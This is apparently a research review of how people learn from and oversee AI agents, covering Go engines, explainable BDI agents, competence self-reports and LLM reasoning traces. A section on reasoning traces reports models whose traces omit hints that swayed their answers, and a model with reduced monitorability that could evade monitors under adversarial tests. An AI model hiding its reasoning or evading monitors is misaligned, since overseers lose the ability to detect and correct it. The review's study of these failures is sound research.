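The gap barely changed in the 19 months when professionals had only AlphaGo's games. It fell clearly after Leela Zero appeared, but only in each player's first 50 moves. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), a shorter version of the study, concludes that professionals learned from the engine's "reasoning processes" and not from its "mere actions".

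### Whether the display made the difference

Players might have improved by late 2017 even without AI. To test this, the researchers used South Korea's compulsory military service, during which players could compete at most once a month and had little time or computing power for studying with engines. The researchers compared the change in these players' gaps with the change for everyone else. A negative number in the table means that the players with access to AI improved more.

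| Period after AlphaGo's victory | AI material available | Effect of access on the gap, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | AlphaGo's games | −0.08 | −0.34 to 0.19 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | Engine lines and win rates | −0.28 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

(The intervals follow from the published standard errors.) By the engine's estimates, an improvement of 0.28 points per move would add about 14 points over 50 moves against an opponent who had not improved.

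Only the second effect is significant, but this doesn't establish that the two differ, because the interval for AlphaGo's games includes an effect of −0.28. The claim that AlphaGo's games taught professionals nothing therefore depends mainly on the flat trend before October 2017, and less on the comparison with soldiers.

Military service is also an imperfect control, because soldiers lost access to both the engines and the training partners and teachers who had been using them. Shin and colleagues tested whether service itself harms play using players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory, and found no significant effect. But isolation probably hurts a player more when everyone else's openings are changing quickly than when the game is stable.

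A larger problem is that Leela Zero's release changed several things at once. Players gained an opponent that was always available and an answer for any position they entered, instead of a limited collection of games. An engine that showed only its chosen move, without lines or percentages, might have helped them just as much. Players had also had more time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, which may have been slow to affect their play. The comparison with soldiers doesn't rule this out, since players outside the army had both the old games and the new tools.

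The display may well have helped, because it let players test an objection and see the engine's reply. But the study can't separate the effect of the lines of play from that of the win rates, which an agent that doesn't plan could also provide. An experiment could separate them by giving one group of players an engine that shows only its best move in any position, a second group the win rates as well, and a third group the full lines.

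### Memorised openings

Professionals may simply have memorized the engine's openings. This fits the pattern of improvement, because openings recur from game to game and middle-game positions seldom do. If the displays had taught players to judge positions in general, their play would probably have improved after the 50th move too, but Shin and colleagues found no improvement there. They suggest that later positions may be too complex and varied for players to apply what they learned in one game to another.

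Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They rated the moves with a different engine, KataGo, which makes it less likely that the earlier result came only from players adopting the kinds of moves Leela Zero rates highly. Move quality stayed fairly flat for 66 years and then rose after 2016 and 2017.

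Three of their results count against pure memorisation. Move quality also rose among the roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, even though 99 percent of games no longer match any earlier sequence in the data by move 21. It also rose for moves that players made just after an opponent departed from the engine's line, when a memorised sequence would not help.

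These tests rule out memorising whole games better than memorising smaller pieces. A professional can learn a sequence for one corner and use it on a board that nobody has seen. A player may also have seen a move among another engine's candidates, even if it isn't KataGo's first choice.

The study also found that players began to leave known sequences earlier. The first new move of a game used to be worse than other moves by 0.61 on the researchers' quality scale, but after 2016 the difference was 0.09. This suggests that players had become better at judging unfamiliar ideas, or that many of the new moves came from engines. Because Shin and colleagues treat 2016 and 2017 as a single turning point, their results can't show whether the displays mattered more than AlphaGo's games.

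A separate group, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), reached similar conclusions about timing and stage of play in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*. They analysed 749,190 moves and found that professionals improved most early in the game and that their moves became closer to the engine's suggestions. They also report that younger players and those in countries with more exposure to AI gained more. The difference between countries is further evidence that engines caused the improvement, since the passage of time alone would have affected everyone, but it doesn't show which feature of the engines was responsible.

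### Better play is not the same as understanding the engine

The Go studies measured how well people played. They didn't test whether the professionals could predict Leela Zero's next move, explain why it rated one move above another, or find a position it evaluated wrongly. A player can also have a small gap without learning anything. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine during an online match. Her average gap over her first 50 moves was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other matches. Shin and colleagues present the case as evidence that their measure works. It does detect good moves, but it detects moves copied from an engine equally well.

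The grandmaster test is harder to classify. The players were looking for the best move, but an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The score therefore measures both chess skill and agreement with AlphaZero, and the two can't be separated when AlphaZero is nearly always right. A grandmaster who learned that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do might use this to play better, to predict AlphaZero, or both.

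Both the Human-AI Gap and the puzzle score also use the engine's moves as the standard, so rightly rejecting one counts as a mistake. Neither can measure how well a player finds faults in an agent's reasoning, the skill tested in the Tug of War experiments.

Researchers could test whether grandmasters understand the engine by using the weaker of Schut and colleagues' two AlphaZero versions. The grandmasters would study that version's lines, then predict its moves in new positions where the stronger version had found a better move. A player who had learned only about chess would tend to choose the better move and so predict the weaker version's move incorrectly.

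## Agents that explain themselves from a model of their goals, design or competence

The lines of play that a chess or Go engine displays describe the game, but not what the engine was built to do, how its parts fit together or in which positions it tends to go wrong. That information has to come from a self-model. Researchers have built self-models of agents' goals, design and competence, and have trained some networks to predict their own activations. In all of this work, they have to choose whether an agent should explain itself from the model it acts on or from a separate one.

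### Models made only for explaining

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) reviews research on how people explain things to each other and argues for keeping a separate model "merely for the purpose of explanation". His example is a program that sorts pictures of spiders, insects and similar animals. The program's own calculations are a poor source for explaining why a picture is in one group instead of another, so Miller would add a simpler symbolic model that records events such as the detection of a certain property. He would do this even for a decision tree, which people can already read.

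The research he reviews suggests that this is because people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They seldom want every cause of a decision, and are usually content with one or two that explain the difference. A model built for making decisions need not be organised around such differences.

One objection is that a separate model can stop matching what the agent does. Miller concedes that it may be only an approximation, and an approximation may fail in exactly the case the user asks about. For example, the decision trees that imitated agents in the StarCraft II study got nearly a third of one agent's choices wrong. Developers may also change an agent and forget to update its explanatory model. This is a practical worry, because the review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) found that agents that plan ahead mostly get their explanatory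 knowledge from handwritten models or from logs of their internal states.

A designer can test an explanatory model by having it predict the agent's actions in new situations. This would expose many errors but not all, because a model can predict the right action for the wrong reason.

An agent's explanations can come from a separate model or directly from the goals and beliefs it acts on. *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010) compares the two approaches. A separate model lets designers fine-tune the explanations but requires more modelling. It isn't obvious that explanations taken directly from the agent's goals and beliefs will be any good, so the researchers tested them on users.

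### Goals and beliefs

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs and goals as separate statements that a program can read. A belief, such as "the lift is working", may be false. The agent usually selects from plans that its designers wrote, each with a condition for when it applies, so it doesn't have to search ahead. In this respect it is more like R5, the small robot with the plan display, than a chess engine.

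*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a BDI agent with a goal-plan tree. The main goal is at the top, subgoals branch off below it, and the actions are the leaves. Each branch has a condition that the agent's beliefs must satisfy. A goal may require all its branches in any order, all of them in a fixed order, or only one. Unlike a search tree, a goal-plan tree contains no predicted states.

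Suppose a delivery robot calls the lift. A program can read three short explanations from the tree:

- **The goal above the action:** the robot wants to reach the third floor.
- **The belief that allowed the action:** the robot believes the lift is working.
- **The next step:** the robot will enter the lift when the doors open.

These explanations help different people. A person standing in front of the lift needs to know the robot's next step, while a caretaker who knows that the lift is out of order can tell from the robot's belief that it has made a mistake.

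Broekens and colleagues compared the same three types of explanation for an agent that cooks pancakes. Thirty people, ten for each type, rated how useful and how natural the explanations of 11 actions were. Explanations that gave the goal were rated slightly higher on average, but the best type depended on the action, and for three actions it was the one that gave the next step. The participants also composed their own explanations from elements of the tree. Every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal. For an action in a fixed sequence, the researchers recommend adding the belief that allowed it. For a choice between alternatives, they suggest giving the goal, the condition for the choice and the condition for the goal.

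Around the same time, in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) studied virtual characters in training simulations. They reasoned that trainees learn more when they understand why the characters act as they do, and asked 20 trainees which of four types of explanation they found most useful.

### Adults, children and experts

Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, compared children with adults at a camp for children with type 1 diabetes. The participants were 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help an imaginary boy called Jimmy, such as telling him to take sugar when his blood sugar was low. For each action, it offered two explanations:

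- **Goal:** it wanted to teach Jimmy to cope with low blood sugar.
- **Belief:** Jimmy did not yet know how to correct it.

The participants chose the explanation that best helped them understand the action.

Adults and children both preferred explanations that gave the robot's goal. The median adult chose the goal for seven of the nine actions and the median child for six (p = 0.042 for the difference). Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the groups may differ because adults want to know the purpose of a lesson, or because children are keener to see things from a robot's point of view. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities, and a difference of one choice in nine is a weak reason to build different robots for adults and children.

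Prior knowledge may matter more than age. Kaptein and colleagues compare their result with three earlier studies: the pancake study and two on firefighting, including the one by Harbers and colleagues. People who knew the task preferred explanations that gave goals, and people who didn't preferred beliefs. The families at the camp knew diabetes well, so their preference for goals fits this pattern. One possible reason is that newcomers need the belief to know when an action is appropriate, while experts can see this without help. Miller cites similar research showing that people leave out a belief when it is already clear to the listener. Model reconciliation similarly supplies only the facts that the user is missing.

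In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) found evidence that explanations with only one element, such as a single goal or belief, are too short. Their participants were especially likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, which state that the agent preferred one option to others. Like a rejected branch of a search tree, a valuing shows what the agent could have done instead.

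### Whether goals and beliefs help

Participants in these studies said which explanations they preferred or found useful, but they weren't asked to predict what the agent would do or find its mistakes. People can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them, so the results can guide the wording and length of explanations but don't show whether people understood the agent better.

Winikoff (2026) tested contrastive answers, which explain why the agent did one thing instead of another. There was some evidence that people preferred them to full explanations, and that they increased trust, confidence in the system and people's sense of understanding it. But explaining had no clear benefit over not explaining, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. These measures still concern what people think of the system, and a good explanation of an unreliable agent may lower their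 trust in it.

Kaptein's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, reports that children sometimes followed a robot's suggestions for tasks more often when it did not explain them. The explanations did some harm if the suggestions were good for the child, but if a child had a sensible reason to do something else, the explanation may have helped them notice that reason.

The strongest argument for showing beliefs is that a person who knows the facts can spot a false one, which matters because a BDI agent acts on its stored beliefs and a false one can cause a bad action. This argument is still untested. An experiment could give a delivery robot a false belief about a lift or a door and measure whether people find the error faster when the robot's explanations cite beliefs than when they cite goals. It should also include errors in the conditions of the tree, because a robot that takes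 the lift during a fire alarm may have only true beliefs but be following a badly written plan.

### A model of the agent's design

Someone new to a system may have more basic questions, such as what it is for and what its terms mean. Ashok Goel's group at Georgia Tech answers these using a Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK) model. Tasks describe what the system is meant to achieve, with the inputs and outputs of each. Methods describe how it carries out a task, usually by dividing it into smaller ones. Knowledge covers the concepts and information it uses.

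Goel, Sikka and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model of the Agent's Design*, built a question-answering program called AskJill for Skillsync, which matches companies that need to train staff with colleges that offer courses. AskJill's model contained 41 terms and ten tasks. It answers a question in four steps:

1. A trained classifier works out what kind of question it is, for instance a request for a definition or for the goal of a task.
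2. A set of rules turns the question into a database query about a particular term or task.
3. The database returns the stored answer.
4. If AskJill's confidence is high enough, it puts the answer into conversational English. If it has no answer, it can suggest topics that it knows about.

When a user asks "What is an alignment score?", AskJill answers that it represents how well a training plan covers what the company asked for. A college whose plan received a low score would probably want to know which parts of the request the plan missed. AskJill can't answer that, because its model describes Skillsync in general and keeps no record of individual decisions. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose storing a trace of each decision.

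During a trial, seven users asked AskJill 219 questions, and it answered 200 of them (91 percent) correctly. Ten of the 19 failures were on questions outside its subject, such as one about the weather. Another eight were on questions that used terms the developers had since removed from Skillsync's interface. AskJill also answered all 1,511 questions in its training data, but that is weak evidence of how well it answers new ones.

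A help window can score well on the questions people ask it even if its model leaves out much of what they want to know. Before building AskJill, the researchers showed a prototype of Skillsync to 15 potential users and collected 52 questions. Only 18 fell into the two categories AskJill was designed to handle, tasks (16) and vocabulary (two). The others were about Skillsync's data, the conclusions it draws from them, the context of the interaction and the process it follows. Many of the task questions were about how to use the program, such as how to add a competency, so a good manual could have answered them.

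### Language models that phrase the answer

Later systems from the group use a language model to find and phrase the answer. Sushri, Dass and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents*, added this ability to VERA, which helps students build and simulate models of ecosystems. VERA's core developers wrote its TMK model by hand from the software's documentation. The top-level task is to finish an ecology experiment, which divides into editing a model and finishing a simulation. The methods are diagrams of states and the transitions between them.

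The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo first classifies a student's question as about how VERA does something, about anything else in the TMK model, or unanswerable. A search program then picks the four entries in the TMK model most similar to the question, and the language model writes an answer from them and refines it. For a question about how to make the best use of VERA's output, the four entries had similarity scores between 63.2 and 65.2 percent, which gives the program little basis for ranking one above another.

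This arrangement handles freer wording than AskJill's, but it has two possible sources of error. The handwritten model may be wrong about VERA, and the language model may misreport the handwritten model. The language model has instructions to use only the supplied entries and to admit when it can't find an answer, but these instructions can't correct an outdated entry.

Sushri and colleagues tested the system with 66 questions, most of them adapted from published lists of questions people ask about AI. The developer of the explanation program rated each answer high, medium or low for completeness, relevance and accuracy, and a second researcher reviewed some of the ratings. Every answer was rated high on all three measures, except one rated medium for relevance. No students took part in the test, and the researchers acknowledge that their familiarity with the system may have influenced the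 results.

The ratings also seem generous for one type of question. The answer to "Why did my simulation give this particular output?" was among those given full marks. As the paper describes it, the explanation program receives the question and the design model but no record of the student's simulation. It can accurately explain how VERA produces outputs in general, but apparently not why the rabbits died out in a particular student's simulation.

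A fairer test would have students use VERA with the explanations or with its ordinary documentation, then predict how a change to their model would affect the simulation. The design model may well help them make that prediction, as the tutorial helped people learning about a robot's control system.

### Estimating the chance of success

Explanations of goals and design usually assume that the agent can do its job. Before assigning a task, a user first needs to know whether this is true. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose that the agent should work this out for itself and report it. Their framework is called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence and divides an agent's competence into five questions:

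| Factor | What the agent estimates |
|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the results are likely to meet the user's standard |
| Solver quality | Whether its planning algorithm is good enough for the task |
| Model and data validity | Whether its world model fits the real situation |
| Alignment with intent | Whether it has understood what the user wants |
| Past experience | How it has done on similar tasks |

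The paper works out only the first two in detail. The other three raise what its authors consider fundamental difficulties.

A planning agent can assess the possible outcomes of a task by simulating it many times with the world model it already has and recording how each attempt turns out. These simulations show how often chance events prevent the outcome the agent intends, which a single plan does not show.

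Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, applied this to a simulated robot crossing a grid. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost one for every move. Patches of debris could push it off course at random. For each map, it simulated 100 crossings and compared the good results, those above zero, with the bad ones. Let $G$ be the total of all positive results divided by 100, and let $L$ be the same for the negative results, with the minus sign dropped. The robot converts the ratio of $G$ to $L$ into a score from −1 to 1. The printed formula can't produce a negative score, so it probably contains a mistake, but this version has the intended range:

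$$\text{score}=\frac{G-L}{G+L}$$

Suppose the robot reaches the goal in 80 of 100 simulations, earning 70 points each time, and falls into a crater in the other 20, losing 110 points each time. Then $G$ is 56, $L$ is 22 and the score is 0.44. The robot reports one of five levels, from "very bad" to "very good". A score between 0.25 and 0.75 counts as "good", so the user would see a sentence saying that the robot has good confidence in reaching the goal.

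The researchers set the dividing line at zero. In practice, the user would set it, and a stricter user would get a less confident report from the same robot. Someone who doesn't know where the line was set therefore can't interpret the report.

### Whether competence reports improve decisions

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online. Participants saw only the part of the map near the robot and the parts it had already explored. They could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abandon the task, and could switch between the first two at any time. Each task started with five bonus points. Participants lost all five for a crash, three for giving up and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand. If we ignore steering by hand, letting the robot drive was the better choice only when its chance of success was above 40 percent, so an accurate report of that chance was useful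 for deciding.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a robot that gave either informed reports or reports chosen at random. They independently varied whether the robot drove well or made a random move about half the time. Everyone also did some tasks without a report.

People had significantly fewer crashes with informed reports than with none (p < 0.0001). They also gave up more often, perhaps because they took a low score as a sign that a map was difficult. Giving up can be the right decision, so this is consistent with better judgement, but it also means that the reduction in crashes overstates the increase in completed tasks.

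The effect was probably small. Conlon and colleagues call it moderate and report a Cramér's V of 0.22 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), but their test statistic and sample size imply about 0.15. The test also treated the 904 tasks as independent, although each person did several, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The researchers didn't test whether informed reports led to fewer crashes than random ones, which would have been the most informative comparison. Any message about confidence may remind people that the robot can fail and make them more careful. If random reports prevented as many crashes, basing the reports on simulations would not have reduced crashes any further.

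Another weakness is that the reports may have overstated the competence of the robot that drove badly. The paper says the robot based its report on simulations of its proper driving policy, but half of the participants had a robot that made random moves instead about half the time. Unless the researchers also simulated those moves, the "informed" reports described a better driver than the one people were using. Any separate self-model can drift from the agent's actual behavior in this way.

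People reported slightly more trust in the robot's capability and reliability when it gave informed reports, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). How well the robot drove had a much larger effect, about one standard deviation on both ratings. An honest report should increase trust on easy maps and reduce it on hard ones, so a rise in average trust would be the wrong aim. The researchers therefore also measured how people divided the driving between themselves and the robot, and they conclude that the reports brought trust into line with the robot's ability. They mention an earlier study by Israelsen with promising preliminary results for both trust and performance in a supervisory task.

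A simulation can predict only the failures that the world model allows for, and better experiments can't remove this limit. The robot's world model included debris that could push it off course, so its simulations did too. If its map had been missing a crater on its route, every simulation would have left the crater out, and the robot would have reported high confidence before driving into it. An estimate of the model's validity is meant to catch such cases, but it is one of the three factors that Israelsen and colleagues have yet to work out in detail. Until they do, users should treat a low score as a warning and a high one as conditional on the map being right.

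### Networks trained to predict themselves

In all these systems, people designed the self-model or the procedure that produces it. A network can also learn one. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or text and, at the same time, to predict some of their own internal activations. The training minimises a combined error:

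$$L = L_{\text{task}} + w\,L_{\text{self}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error in classification, $L_{\text{self}}$ is the error in self-prediction, and $w$ sets how much the second matters.

A network can reduce the second error by becoming better at prediction or by making its activations easier to predict. The researchers expected the latter to make the network simpler. They measured simplicity by the spread of the network's weights and by its real log canonical threshold, a measure from statistical learning theory of how complex a trained network effectively is. Both fell, and they fell further as the researchers gave self-prediction more weight.

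They suggest that self-modelling could make an agent easier for others to predict, which would help with cooperation. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiments involved no human observers. Simpler weights also don't necessarily make behaviour easier to predict, since people see only what a network does, and two networks of different complexity can give the same answers.

Researchers could test whether self-prediction makes agents easier for people to predict by training two groups of agents to perform equally well, one with self-prediction and one without, and asking people to predict what both will do. Even if people predicted the self-predicting agents more accurately, the benefit would come from a change in the agents, not from seeing their self-models. The learned self-model consists of predicted activations, which most users would not understand. Language models can describe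 themselves in words, but researchers would need to test the accuracy of those descriptions separately.

### Which self-model to show

A competence estimate is the self-model most worth showing to someone deciding whether to use an agent, because there is at least some evidence that showing it prevents failures. Goals and beliefs are easy to show if the agent already acts on them, and seeing the beliefs may help people find errors. A design model suits newcomers, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

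| Representation | Question it answers | Evidence with people |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What is the agent trying to achieve? | Adults and children at a diabetes camp preferred goals to beliefs (Kaptein and colleagues); no test of prediction |
| Beliefs | Why did the agent think this action was appropriate? | People new to a task preferred beliefs in an earlier study; no test of whether they find false beliefs |
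| Next step in the goal-plan tree | What will the agent do now? | People rated it best for three of 11 cooking actions (Broekens and colleagues) |
| Task-Method-Knowledge model | What is the system for, and how does it work in general? | AskJill correctly answered 200 of 219 questions from seven users (Goel and colleagues); no test of understanding |
| Simulated chance of success | Should I give the agent this task? | Fewer crashes but more abandoned tasks among 155 people; no significant rise in reported trust (Conlon and colleagues) |
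| Learned prediction of its own activations | None that a user would ask; it changes the network itself | None in the 2024 study |

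## Language models that show their reasoning and describe themselves

Agents built on language models often write a plan before they act and a reasoning trace as they work, and they also answer questions about what they are and what they would do. This text is in ordinary language, so people can read it without a probe or special interface. Whether it shows the agent's search depends on how it relates to the computation that chose the action.

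### How a reasoning trace differs from a search tree

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written becomes input for the next token. The reasoning trace can therefore influence the answer, unlike an explanation added afterwards. If the model writes down an intermediate result of 16, it can use that number ten sentences later.

But each token also results from a large computation in the activations, which the model doesn't have to write down. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the activations already represented a rhyme before the model wrote the line leading up to it. There is also no fixed rule for getting from the text to the answer, as there is for getting from a search tree to the chosen action. If a model writes that the morning flight is better because it is cheaper, readers can't tell from the text what it would have chosen at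 equal prices. They would have to change the prices and run the model again. Rejected options in a trace also come without values or visit counts, and the model may never have been close to choosing them.

Users often don't see the trace itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. A summary may be inaccurate about the trace, which may itself be an inaccurate account of the model's computation.

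### What traces leave out

One way to measure faithfulness is to add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to multiple-choice questions. When the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful trace would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

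Someone reading the traces would therefore usually have missed the reason for the switch. The figures don't mean that most of the text in a trace is false, because the test covers only one influence on the answer. Multiple-choice questions are a hard test, since a model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning. Written reasoning is more useful to the model when a problem needs a long calculation.

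A trace can be useful for oversight without being completely faithful. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually another AI model, can read the trace and detect something such as an attempt to cheat. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In the model card, OpenAI also rated Astra's monitorability significantly below that of GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

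OpenAI's findings indicate that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. These findings come largely from tests in which the evaluators told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hid its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also says Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. That is reassuring, but a less monitorable trace makes it harder to notice if the model's behaviour gets worse.

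Fortune (2026) reports a related concern about Astra, which uses looped transformers. These pass activations through the same layers several times, so the model can compute more without writing more. The experts Fortune consulted feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. If a model did all its planning in such loops, its plan would be implicit, and an observer would have to decode it, as with the Sokoban network.

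### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Even a trace that influences the answer can mislead readers if they misjudge which parts of it had an effect. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 simple arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time, had the model rewrite a later target sentence, and checked whether the target's meaning changed. They removed randomness from the models' output, so only the deletion could cause a change.

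The 80 participants, all university graduates, answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which would change the target if deleted. As a hint, participants also saw the start of what the model would have written instead.

Participants in Levy and colleagues' study chose correctly 29.0 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48 percent. A science background, familiarity with reasoning traces and time spent on a question made no significant difference. The average was 37.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9 percent for Qwen3's, which is below chance. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right 40 percent of the time. (The abstract gives 42 percent, which is impossible with 25 questions.) The study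 did not measure trust.

One of their examples suggests a narrower reading of the result. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model begins its next thought differently. Deleting the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, which would be the natural choice, has no such effect, presumably because the model can still read the length in the problem.

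The test therefore counts a phrase as a cause if it affects the order of the text, but doesn't count a necessary fact if it appears twice. The results are good evidence that people can't tell what influences the wording from one sentence to the next, but weaker evidence that they misjudge what the answer depends on, because the questions were about a later sentence and not the final answer.

### Judging answers with and without a trace

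Palod and colleagues tested the more practical skill of deciding whether to accept an answer. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

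The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other groups also saw one addition: the full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments | Explanations rated helpful |
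|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In its figures, this share was lower for people who saw the trace (41.9 percent) than for people who saw only the answer (47.3 percent), although the paper states that traces significantly increased it. People who saw the trace accepted about as many wrong answers and more correct ones.

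This isn't strong evidence that traces help, either. With about 200 judgments per condition, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in correct judgments runs from roughly −3 to 16 percentage points. Only the arguments for and against clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of correct ones, but those differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

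After each answer, participants said whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached it. They rated the argument for the answer most helpful, although a different model wrote it and it could not report how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer. Participants accepted 86.7 percent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 percent when they didn't, but they judged a smaller share correctly when they found it helpful (55.8 percent, against 66.7 percent). Perhaps a persuasive trace made them less critical, or perhaps they called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

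Editing may also make the text that people see more persuasive. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), a model condensed a long trace into three reasons for the decision, following instructions to write in the first person as if "figuring things out in the moment". If trust rose, as the title states, people were responding to a justification written after the decision was made, in a style that resembled live reasoning.

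### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

An agent that books flights or moves money can do harm before anyone reads its trace, so some designs show the plan before the agent acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use such an agent for six simulated everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by then. It wrote a numbered plan and turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer.

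Of the four groups, one could edit the plan, one could check and correct each action, one could do both, and one could do neither. Three of the six original plans contained a flaw. The table shows how often the agent completed each task correctly.

| Task | Original plan | No control | Edit plan | Correct actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
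| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan significantly improved the result on the currency task and worsened it on the alarm task. On average, editing made plans slightly worse, mostly because people damaged good ones. Correcting the agent's actions significantly helped only on the trip task. Both editing and correcting made people less confident and increased their workload.

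He and colleagues also asked whether people trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score for calibrated trust was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. With three good plans and three flawed ones, someone who trusted all six would score 0.50, and people came close to doing that. In the groups that could not edit, 79 to 97 percent trusted each flawed plan, and 81 to 97 percent trusted each good one. The groups' ratings of their overall trust in the agent did not differ significantly.

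The currency plan shows why the flaws were easy to miss. It put two exchanges into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so the agent skipped one. The plan looks fine to anyone who forgets that rule. To spot such flaws, people needed to understand both what the text meant and how the agent would use it.

A good plan did not guarantee good actions either. In the trip task, the agent often picked an itinerary that conflicted with the request, despite a flawless plan. Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan failed. An agent that plans in words must interpret each step later and can get it wrong, whereas a chess engine's principal variation already contains the move it will play.

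Everyone in the experiment saw the plan, so the results can't show whether seeing a plan is better than seeing nothing. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people who trust nearly every tidy plan would still miss the rest.

### Reviewing what an agent has done

Many people would rather leave an agent to work and check the result later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, a description of every action, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

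In the first study, people used the ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Six times, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only half of the people affected noticed.

The second study compared three hand-made summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of requirements for the answer that also listed the assumptions the agent had made.

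| Share of outputs judged correctly | Flowchart | Text with links | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct outputs | 92% | 83% | 100% |

When people accepted a wrong output, they often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows a sensible series of steps but hides the mistakes within them. However, the percentages for wrong outputs represent only 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each format also had its own tasks, so the flowchart tasks may have been harder.

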